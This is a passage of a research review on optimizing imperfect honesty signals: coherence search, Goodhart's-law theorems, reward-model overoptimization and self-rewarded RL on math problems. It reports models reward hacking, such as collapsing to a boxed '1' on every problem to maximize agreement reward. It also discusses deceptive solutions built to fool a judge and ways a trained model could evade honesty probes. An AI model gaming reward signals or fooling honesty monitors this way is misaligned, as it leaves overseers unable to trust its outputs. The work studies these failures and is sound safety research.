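Suppose there are 1,000 yes-no questions, and the model predicts the correct answers so well that encoding them takes just 100 bits. At 95% confidence, a learner with 1,000 labels is guaranteed only 36% accuracy. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 41,000 labels, or 41 for every question. The bounds give a reason to prefer a pretrained model as the prior, but they don't explain accuracies like those in the table.

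More importantly, the theorem assumes $N$ labels, which label-free methods don't have. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining text takes the place of these labels, so that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to maximizing accuracy on labels with a penalty for complexity. Label-free methods need this conjecture more than any other part of the theory, but the argument for it is heuristic.

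### A well-rehearsed myth

The theory predicts some failures. Qiu and colleagues say that the correct answers must be more coherent than an average policy drawn from the prior, or the search may settle on a coherent but false set of answers. They also expect failures when the questions come from a narrow field that the training data barely cover.

But the search looks for the most coherent policy, so beating the average isn't enough. Consider three false statements about Columbus:

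- Educated Europeans in 1492 thought the earth was flat.
- Columbus's critics feared that his ships would fall off the edge.
- He sailed to prove that the earth is round.

People usually tell these as one story. Someone who doubts it may still get one part wrong. Suppose that a model has learned the following probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Answers | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
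| All three marked true (the myth) | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| All three marked false (correct) | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Only one marked true | 0.15 for each of the three ways | 2.74 |
| Two marked true | 0 | – |

When the statements are taken separately, the model marks each one true with probability 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, so it would correctly reject all three. An average draw takes 2.25 bits, so the correct answers also pass the test of being more coherent than average. But the myth is the most coherent policy, so searching for the most coherent policy makes all three answers wrong.

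Mutual predictability favors the myth even more strongly. The model assigns "true" a probability of 100% for the third statement when the other two are marked true, but assigns "false" a probability of only 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15) = 62.5% when the other two are marked false.

Coherence-based methods don't always favor popular myths over the truth. Internal coherence maximization reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA's misconceptions with a 70-billion-parameter model. A model of that size may have been trained on enough corrections to learn the pattern "this is a popular myth". There is less reason to expect similar results on errors that few people have noticed.

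Coherence can also make answers more uniform in ways unrelated to truth. Qiu and colleagues ran Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions. After many rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones, and the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setup where the effect was especially clear, but the result shows that a search for coherence can settle on one persona.

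Another of their experiments bears more directly on honesty. For groups of related math problems, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. The judge was a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters. When it scored solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But including related solutions in the context raised the probability of the honest ones more, and the size of this increase separated the two kinds better than the judge's direct assessment did.

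Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful, but the Columbus example shows that this goes too far. GPT-5 was also following an instruction to deceive, and had not learned to keep its solutions consistent with one another. Christiano and colleagues' reporter that plays the "look consistent game" would keep its answers consistent.

### Searching for answers or changing the model

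All the probabilities in the Columbus table come from one model. If that model stays fixed, a search can choose among the eight possible sets of answers, but it can't make any of them more coherent. The best score is −1.74, and a set of answers that contradicts most of what the model has learned will score poorly however long the search runs.

Training removes this limit. If a developer trains the model on the myth until it gives those three answers a probability of 0.99, their description length falls from 1.74 bits to about 0.01. The answers haven't changed, so they are no more accurate. Training the model on the correct answers, or training it to answer "true" to everything, would have the same effect on the score. The highest possible coherence is zero, and a model can reach it with any set of answers if it becomes certain of them.

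Some kinds of over-optimization can happen even when the model is fixed. Qiu and colleagues used Gibbs sampling to improve a small Llama model's answers to grade-school math problems, changing only the examples in its prompt. Average accuracy on the 100 problems in each run rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. But in early trials, the search sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but less accurate answers. They reduced the problem by generating half of the new answers with the original prompt, which kept the search closer to what the model would have said at the start.

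Some methods train models while keeping the fixed reference. In a version of Gibbs sampling for fine-tuning, Qiu and colleagues train a new copy of the original model in each round and use it to revise some of the answers. Only the answers carry over to the next round, not the changes to the weights. They contrast this with repeatedly training the same model on its own outputs, which usually makes it collapse.

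The version of internal coherence maximization that Wen and colleagues used for Claude 4 Sonnet crosses this line. It divides the statements into groups and relabels each group with a model trained on the others. It then trains the model on all the new labels and uses the trained model to start the next round. Later rounds therefore measure coherence using a model that has already learned from earlier labels. The resulting assistant did well, so a method that does this can still work, but a rise in coherence between rounds is no longer evidence that the labels have improved.

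The choice of model used to measure coherence can matter even without such a loop. Qiu and colleagues measured the coherence of answers from eight chatbots and compared it with the chatbots' ratings in a public ranking. Using a larger model for the measurement improved the match most when it was a base model and least when it was a chat model. The sample is small and the ratings partly reflect popularity, but the pattern fits the finding that training on preferences damages calibration.

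The same distinction applies to agreement. Suppose a calibrated model's ten answers to a question split 4, 3 and 3, so the most common answer has about a 40% chance of being right. If we only report that answer, the split is still there to warn us that it may be wrong. If we train the model by rewarding that answer, all ten answers can become the same and the semantic entropy can fall from 1.57 bits to zero, while the chance that the answer is right stays at about 40%.

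## What does theory predict when an imperfect signal is optimized?

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make its agreement uninformative. Whether other imperfect signals fail in this way depends on what kind of errors they make. Several teams have proved theorems about this, usually for a generic goal such as answer quality. The theorems aren't specifically about honesty, so applying them to honesty signals requires further assumptions.

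### Measure, goal and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a very simple model. Each candidate, which could be an answer or a whole trained model, has a true value $G$, but developers can only see a measure

$$M=G+\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the error. For an honesty signal, $M$ is the score and $G$ is how honest the candidate really is. Developers keep only the candidates in the top fraction $\alpha$ of $M$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more optimization pressure.

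Under weak Goodhart, more pressure keeps raising $M$, but $G$ eventually levels off. Under strong Goodhart, more pressure makes $G$ fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the two by the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the remaining candidates, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one.

That correlation can be misleading. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls toward zero because the remaining candidates all have similar scores, but $G$ keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

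### Why the tail of the error matters

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average, and in a heavy tail, extreme values are not very rare. Suppose that $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and that the error is independent of $G$, so a bad answer is as likely as a good one to get an inflated score. To pass a threshold of 3, a perfect answer ($G = 1$) needs an error of at least 2, and a worthless one ($G = 0$) needs an error of at least 3. The table shows how many times more likely the perfect answer is to pass than the worthless one, for three kinds of error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

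| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 718 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 32,100 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 82 million | 7.4 | 1.7 |

With normal error, raising the threshold increasingly favors good answers. With exponential error, their advantage stays the same, so $G$ levels off, which is called weak Goodhart. Power-law error has a heavy tail, so an error of 5 is not much rarer than an error of 4. The advantage of good answers therefore shrinks toward 1 as the threshold rises, and selection becomes almost random. $G$ rises, then falls back to its average, which is called strong Goodhart.

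El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. Trouble can start when $\alpha$ is about as small as the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. In terms of the correlation $\rho$ between $M$ and $G$ before any selection, that is

$$\alpha\approx\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}.$$

A correlation of 0.99 therefore allows selecting about the top 14% at the narrowest, and a correlation of 0.9 allows only about the top half. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Choosing the best of $n$ samples is roughly like selecting the top $1/n$, so a correlation of 0.99 allows choosing the best of about seven samples at most. The most accurate consistency check for forecasters had a correlation of 0.92, for which the rule gives the top 43%.

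But the rule only describes bad cases, so developers can't tell from a correlation alone how hard they can select. If the errors are normal, a signal with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until developers select about one candidate in 50 billion. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the goal had a heavy tail too, selection began to do harm at around one candidate in 4 million, whereas the rule would have put that point at one in 256.

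### A thousand answers

A signal can separate honest from dishonest answers well overall and still fail among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers: 500 are honest and score between 0.7 and 0.9, 490 are dishonest and score between 0.3 and 0.6, and 10 are dishonest and score 0.99. The AUROC is 0.98, because each honest answer outscores 490 of the 500 dishonest ones. The top half is 98% honest, with 490 honest answers and the 10 high-scoring dishonest ones, but the top 1% is entirely dishonest.

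If a developer draws $n$ answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the kept answer is honest when the draw includes at least one honest answer and none of the ten bad ones. This happens with probability $0.99^n-0.49^n$.

| Samples drawn | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best-scoring answer is honest | 50% | 74% | 93% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

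With 69 or more samples, selecting by the signal is worse than picking an answer at random, because the large errors in this example all belong to dishonest answers. If the error were independent of answer quality, a better answer would always be at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one, so selection would never do worse than a random draw.

Honesty signals may well have errors of this kind, since a lie designed to look honest will get an inflated score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage can then be unlimited. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal $G$, but its tail is heaviest where $G$ is lowest. As selection on the signal gets stronger, the average $G$ of the selected items falls toward minus infinity.

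They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive it is. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across many settings of the algorithm. The best of 100,000 settings had a true value of 56,539, while the one the measure ranked highest had 986.

Even light-tailed errors can be a problem if they depend on the goal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso describe a signal that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. Almost all the extreme scores then go to mediocre answers, because only they have any error to inflate their scores. Average quality gets stuck within the mediocre range, whereas independent light-tailed error would let it grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues say it returns to the overall average of 0. It actually approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range,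 since normal error still favors the better answers there.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi found that a lighter tail can make the outcome worse when low values of the goal go together with large errors. In their example, the average goal shrinks in proportion to $m^{-(b-1)}$ as the threshold $m$ rises, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 if $b$ is 3 and by 16 if $b$ is 5. They also showed that dependence between the goal and the error isn't always harmful. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder keeps improving the goal.

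### How much a penalty for drifting helps

KL regularization, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, works well when a bad output has only a small advantage in measured reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The best has a measured reward of 0.62 and makes up 49% of the original model's samples, while the worst has a measured reward of 0.64 and makes up 2%.

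Without a penalty, maximizing the reward would produce only the worst output. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal solution multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescales. The worst output becomes more likely than the best only if $e^{0.02/\beta}$ exceeds 24.5, which requires $\beta$ below about 0.006.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this protection can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. A model can make extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more common and leave everything else almost unchanged. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-2.5}$. Giving outputs above 1,000 a total probability of 1% raises the average reward by at least about 10 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.12 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Giving outputs above 1,000,000 a total probability of 0.001% also raises the average by at least about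 10, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.0002 nats. The average reward can therefore grow enormously while the model hardly improves.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, by sampling and by searching for text with very high rewards, and mostly found light ones. A bounded reward also rules out this failure. An honesty probe's output is usually bounded between 0 and 1, but the raw number that goes into the sigmoid function is not, so developers who reward the raw number lose this protection. Bounding the score still wouldn't help with the ten dishonest answers at 0.99.

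Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward for the original model's behavior, but optimizing the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than at the start. They prove that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Chi-squared divergence weighs rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example with 1,000 answers, moving all the probability to the top 1% produces 6.6 times as much KL divergence as moving it to the top half, but 99 times as much chi-squared divergence.

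*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarizes the required penalty as proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ here is the correlation between measured and true reward on the original model's behavior. Measuring that correlation requires true rewards, so developers with a label-free signal would have to estimate it on questions they can check and hope that it holds on other questions.

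### Curves that rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect carefully. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its preferences. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and checked what the gold model made of them. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

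$$R=d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad R=d\,(a-b\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning,}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the size of the smaller reward model and its training data. They fitted the first formula on up to 1,000 samples and it correctly predicted what happened at 60,000. They also point out that independent normal error can't explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, likewise suspect that the errors depend on quality.

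These experiments also test an assumption of the model $M=G+\xi$, that selection can stand in for training by gradient steps. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement, so KL divergence isn't a good way to compare pressure across methods. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

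That reasonably supports the assumption over the range they tested. But a signal can pass a demanding best-of-$n$ test and still fail in training. Drawing 60,000 samples will almost never turn up an output with a probability of one in a trillion, whereas training could make that output common through many small steps that each earn a little more reward.

Later work found the same kind of curve elsewhere and worked out when to expect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or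 fall and then rise. Their algorithm finds the turning point but needs data on true rewards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a signal that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

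$$\sqrt{\min(\log N,K)},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log N$, further optimization brings only risk. Doubling the gain means raising $N$ to the fourth power, so if 1,000 comparisons support some gain, supporting twice as much takes about a trillion.

The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons very well, though $\log N$ without the square root often fitted almost as well. The experiments tested selecting and reweighting samples, not training. A label-free signal uses no comparisons, so its information about honesty must come from pretraining, which the formula does not account for.

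### The geometry of reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall of the true reward without relying on random error. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Any reward that depends only on situations and actions increases steadily in one direction through this solid. If the directions for the true and measured rewards are less than 90° apart, moving in the measured reward's direction raises both until the policy reaches a face. The policy can then only slide along the face, which may raise the measured reward while lowering the true one.

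For example, suppose a model can give an honest answer, a non-answer or a polished lie. The signal scores these 0.8, 0 and 1, while the true reward is 1 for an honest answer and 0 otherwise. The model starts by giving each a third of the time. The average score is 0.6, so steepest ascent on the score changes the three frequencies in the proportions +0.2, −0.6 and +0.4. Non-answers disappear first, leaving 44% honest answers and 56% lies. From there, the score can rise only by replacing honest answers with lies. The share of honest answers therefore rises from 33% to 44% and then falls to zero, although the signal and the true reward start out only 71° apart.

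The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the rewards. Training stops as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in measured reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times(\text{steepest possible gain}).$$

Sliding along a face turns the policy away from the measured direction. If it has turned by an angle $\varphi$, its direction could be as much as $\varphi+\theta$ from the true one. Once $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90°, the true reward might be falling.

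In the example, the gain after reaching the face is 0.19 times the steepest possible gain. With the correct angle of 71°, $\sin\theta$ is 0.95, which is above 0.19, so training stops at 44% honesty. But if the developer trusts the signal too much and sets $\theta$ to 10°, $\sin\theta$ is 0.17, which is below 0.19, so training continues until every answer is a lie.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. Stopping early prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall.

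They suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgments or from how the developer learned the reward. This is hard for a label-free honesty signal, because the angle measured on easy questions could be far smaller than the angle on hard ones.

### Is there a general limit?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that optimization of any general-purpose AI system should be limited. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are finite, and the objective doesn't fully capture what developers want. Since developers can't write down the true goal, they can't work out how likely very large gaps between it and the objective are. They therefore can't know in advance where more optimization becomes harmful, and should stop early or restrict the model's capacity.

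The weakest step is the claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default. Maier and colleagues argue that a thin tail is unlikely because the gap can grow along many dimensions that the objective ignores. But not knowing the tail's shape isn't evidence that it is heavy, and most of Karwowski and colleagues' tests showed no fall in true reward. The claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance is more convincing, especially for label-free signals, because the methods for finding it need true rewards or a bound on the error. The argument supports leaving a safety margin but doesn't establish how large it should be.

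*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a stronger result under specific conditions. A sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes does worse than a policy that knows nothing, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount leads to good outcomes. It is unclear how far this applies to honesty signals, because a signal that scores a statement is scoring the model's action, while the theorem concerns objectives that score the results of actions.

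### Three ways an honesty signal could fail

Most of these results assume that the signal is fixed, so the same output always gets the same score. But developers often compute honesty signals from the activations or probabilities of the model they are training. Maier and colleagues mention objectives that shift as the model changes, but leave them out of their main argument. Allowing for such shifts suggests three ways that optimizing the signal could fail. This division is inferred from the theory and has no experimental support yet. A single training run could fail in several of these ways.

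**Outputs shift toward the signal's errors.** The theorems describe a failure in which each output keeps the same score as before, but the model produces more of the outputs that the signal scores wrongly, like the ten answers at 0.99. For example, a model trained with a lie detector might learn to tell the kinds of lies that the detector misses.

**Internal representations change, so the signal measures something else.** Suppose a probe uses only the first of two numbers in a model's activations. Before training, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). After training, they are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probe now gives both the same high score, although the second number still distinguishes them and the model's statements may not have changed. Coherence has a similar weakness, since training can make any set of answers coherent. Computing the signal with a frozen copy of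 the original model keeps the representations it uses from changing, but the trained model can still shift toward outputs that the frozen signal scores incorrectly.

**The signal saturates.** If every output gets the top score, the score can no longer distinguish honest outputs from dishonest ones. The model may have become completely honest, or it may have learned to lie consistently. Agreement rewards are especially prone to saturation because they sharpen the model, concentrating its probability on answers it already favored.

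Developers with some labels can tell these failures apart by keeping a set of labeled outputs from before training and rescoring them with the trained model.

| Failure | Scores on the old labeled outputs | New outputs with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs move | Still separate honest from dishonest | Often dishonest |
| Representations change | No longer separate them | Could be either |
| Signal saturates | Often bunch together | Nearly all outputs, honest or not |

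Without labels, developers can detect only saturation, because the loss of variation is visible in the scores themselves.

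## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

When developers reward a model for agreeing with itself, its accuracy often improves at first, sometimes as much as if it had been trained on the correct answers. If they keep training on a large set of problems, accuracy usually falls, and some models end up giving the same answer to every question. Nearly all the evidence comes from math problems with known answers, so it concerns correctness and is only indirect evidence about honesty.

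### Using the vote as the answer key

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, introduced self-rewarded training, which replaces the answer key with a majority vote. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 math problems.
2. The most common final answer to each problem becomes its label.
3. Every solution that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
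4. The training algorithm updates the weights once to make the rewarded solutions more likely, then moves on to new problems.

If 14 of a model's 32 solutions to a problem give the answer 7 and no other answer appears more than 10 times, those 14 earn the reward whether or not 7 is right. The label, here 7, always comes from the current model, so it can change as the model does.

The model can learn from the vote because the vote is usually right more often than a single sample. Wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, so the right answer can win with well under half of the samples.

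The researchers trained the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on contest problems outside the training data. When trained on MATH (12,000 problems) or on 919 problems from past AIME contests, it did about as well as the same model trained with correct answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it kept pace with the label-trained model at first but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy the label-trained model eventually reached. For each training set, its best accuracy was about double the original model's.

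After the peak on DAPO, accuracy collapsed as the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by a boxed "1". This earns the maximum reward because 32 solutions that all end in "1" agree perfectly.

At 16 problems per step, accuracy peaked about halfway through the first pass over DAPO. Accuracy on MATH collapsed too, but only after more than two passes. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model that isn't specialized in math, also collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH.

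### Why agreement keeps growing

The collapse was sudden, but agreement should rise even without one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why by considering an idealized update on a single problem. The update maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model as it was just before. As with an ordinary KL penalty, the solution multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The reward $r$ is 1 for outputs with the majority answer and 0 for all others. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the probability, its new share is therefore

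$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

Dividing this by the new share of all the other answers gives a simpler rule for the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the reward and the penalty have equal weight, and each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e\approx2.72$. Suppose a wrong answer has a share of 0.60 and the right answer has 0.40. The wrong answer's odds start at 1.5 and rise to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three steps. The table compares this problem with one where the right answer also has 0.40 but three wrong answers have 0.20 each.

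| Updates | Agreement, wrong answer leads | Accuracy, wrong answer leads | Agreement, right answer leads | Accuracy, right answer leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Accuracy starts at 40% on both problems, then falls to near 0% on one and rises to near 100% on the other. Agreement rises on both and is higher throughout on the problem the model ends up getting wrong.

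Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, give a real example of majority voting rewarding a wrong answer. They asked a model for the remainder when −11213141 is divided by 18. The right answer is 13, but the model's most common answer was 4, so majority voting gave the full reward to 4 and nothing to 13.

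He and colleagues prove that this sharpening pushes the share of the majority answer toward 1 as the updates continue. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update raises its share. The second assumption is slightly too weak as stated, because a share could keep rising and still level off below 1, for example at 0.7. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update.

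They checked both assumptions on four problems, using 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed. It started with only 7% to 15% of the votes and passed 98% within 50 steps.

Their main experiments used only eight samples per vote, which makes the first assumption less secure. In the 0.60 and 0.40 example, the right answer would win an eight-sample vote outright about 17% of the time, and another 23% of votes would be ties. Training can sometimes reinforce the right answer by chance, though the wrong one wins far more often.

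The penalty in this derivation measures distance from the previous step, so it doesn't keep the model near its starting point. A penalty for moving away from the original model would limit the total increase in the odds to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, agreement would stop rising at 0.80. But developers usually choose much weaker penalties. Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

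### From sharpening to collapse

Sharpening alone doesn't explain why a model would answer "1" to everything. If each problem kept its original majority answer, the trained model would be about as accurate as a majority vote of the original model, which is normally an improvement. For the model to answer "1" everywhere, the majority answer has to change on most problems, and the theorem assumes that it never changes.

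The theorem also treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new problems pushes the model toward a simple rule that produces agreement on any problem, even one it hasn't seen. Giving the same answer to every problem is one such rule, and when the problems are hard, it may be easier to learn than solving them.

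Their experiment with frozen labels supports this explanation. They took the votes once, from the original model, and used them as labels throughout training. Training remained stable, and the model reached about the same accuracy as the version trained with changing labels. Frozen labels differ from problem to problem, so a model that always answers "1" earns little reward. However, freezing the labels doesn't correct wrong votes.

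Wrong labels alone may also do less harm than expected. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the correct answers to 70% of the training problems with the model's most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved at math and science. However, Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half of the labels were wrong.

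Training can also be unstable when the labels are fixed. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, then trained for 1,024 updates using only those solutions and their votes. Agreement reached 100%, while accuracy on three contest test sets fell to zero. The test was deliberately extreme, since normal training keeps generating new solutions.

Developers can avoid the collapse by stopping early. In the DAPO runs, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and correct answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to find that step. Developers can also watch for a sudden jump in agreement and KL divergence, a possible warning sign that requires no labels. But a model can sharpen toward a wrong answer without any jump, so this check wouldn't catch the problem in the first half of the table.

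### Five rewards and how they fail

Besides agreement, developers can reward a model's certainty, computed from the probabilities it assigned while writing a single solution. He et al. compared majority voting with four certainty rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, and tuned the settings for each.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Ending in the most common answer | Gradual decline |
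| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about the next token, on average | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability for the tokens chosen | Repetition |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole output | Very short answers |

The last reward favors short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token output scores about 0.35 and a 100-token output scores about 0.00003. The two entropy rewards use averages, so a model can raise its score by adding predictable text. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 1 bit, adding 900 repeated tokens with almost no entropy lowers the average to about 0.1 bits.

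When the reward came from majority voting, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of label-based training. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, an example of the strong version of Goodhart's law. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the DAPO dataset.

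Shafayat and colleagues conclude that the rise and fall may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. That fits their results on DAPO, but the difficulty of the problems also matters. When they used only the easiest third of DAPO, training stayed stable for three passes and matched label-based training on the full set. They could identify the easy problems without labels, by the share of votes the winning answer received. Agreement quickly reached about 0.9, which left little reward to gain from a simpler strategy. They acknowledge that longer training might still cause a collapse.

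Results for certainty rewards conflict. In tests by He and colleagues, self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail, but it led to collapse in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. Huang and colleagues trained a small math model on MATH and averaged its accuracy over six tests. The average rose from 33.2% to 34.8% with a certainty reward, 35.7% with an entropy reward, 38.1% with majority voting and 38.3% with correct labels. It reached 38.5% with Huang and colleagues' own reward, which also favors unusual answers when the vote is split. MATH is the dataset on which self-rewarded training lasted longest, so these gains don't show that any of the rewards would keep working on harder problems.

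### One problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only made the model more confident in the answer it initially preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring sample was usually correct.

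Training on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies became more confident in their errors on those problems but switched from wrong to right answers on two problems outside the training data.

This is a real benefit, but the test was easy in one respect. It used the same two problems on which direct training had turned a wrong answer into a right one. On those problems, the model already tended to give its highest scores to correct solutions, so making it more decisive in general could be enough to change its answer.

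### Small datasets and test-time training

Small training sets also seem to protect against collapse. He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and no run on 32 did. The KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that on a small set the model learns the individual answers without changing how it approaches problems in general.

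Agreement rewards are suitable for test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without their labels. On 40 contest problems, accuracy rose and stayed up, and the model also improved on a different contest. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once the model gave a single answer to nearly every problem, all its samples earned the same reward, so the reward could not push it further. The gain over taking a vote among the original model's answers was small, but larger on larger test sets.

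In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, but accuracy on two outside contests had improved. Those gains can't have come from learning correct answers. The model may have learned something more general, such as how to present its final answer. He and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies this as a source of early gains. An improvement on other problems is therefore weak evidence that the majority answers were right.

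"Safe" here means only that the model kept its general ability. It still became certain of wrong answers on the 32 training problems. In test-time training, those are the problems the developer wants solved, and the developer can no longer tell from a split vote that the answers are doubtful.

### The starting model

Since these rewards amplify what a model already favors, results depend heavily on the model. Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on math, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting produced lasting gains only on math and science, and only for a Qwen model with extra math training. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved at science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its outputs became uniform.

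Their conclusion that these rewards work only for models specialized in math is probably too strong. Huang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the same general Qwen model, and majority voting on MATH raised its average from 25.1% to 29.5%, compared with 30.1% for correct labels. The tasks and training length differed, so the two results may not conflict.

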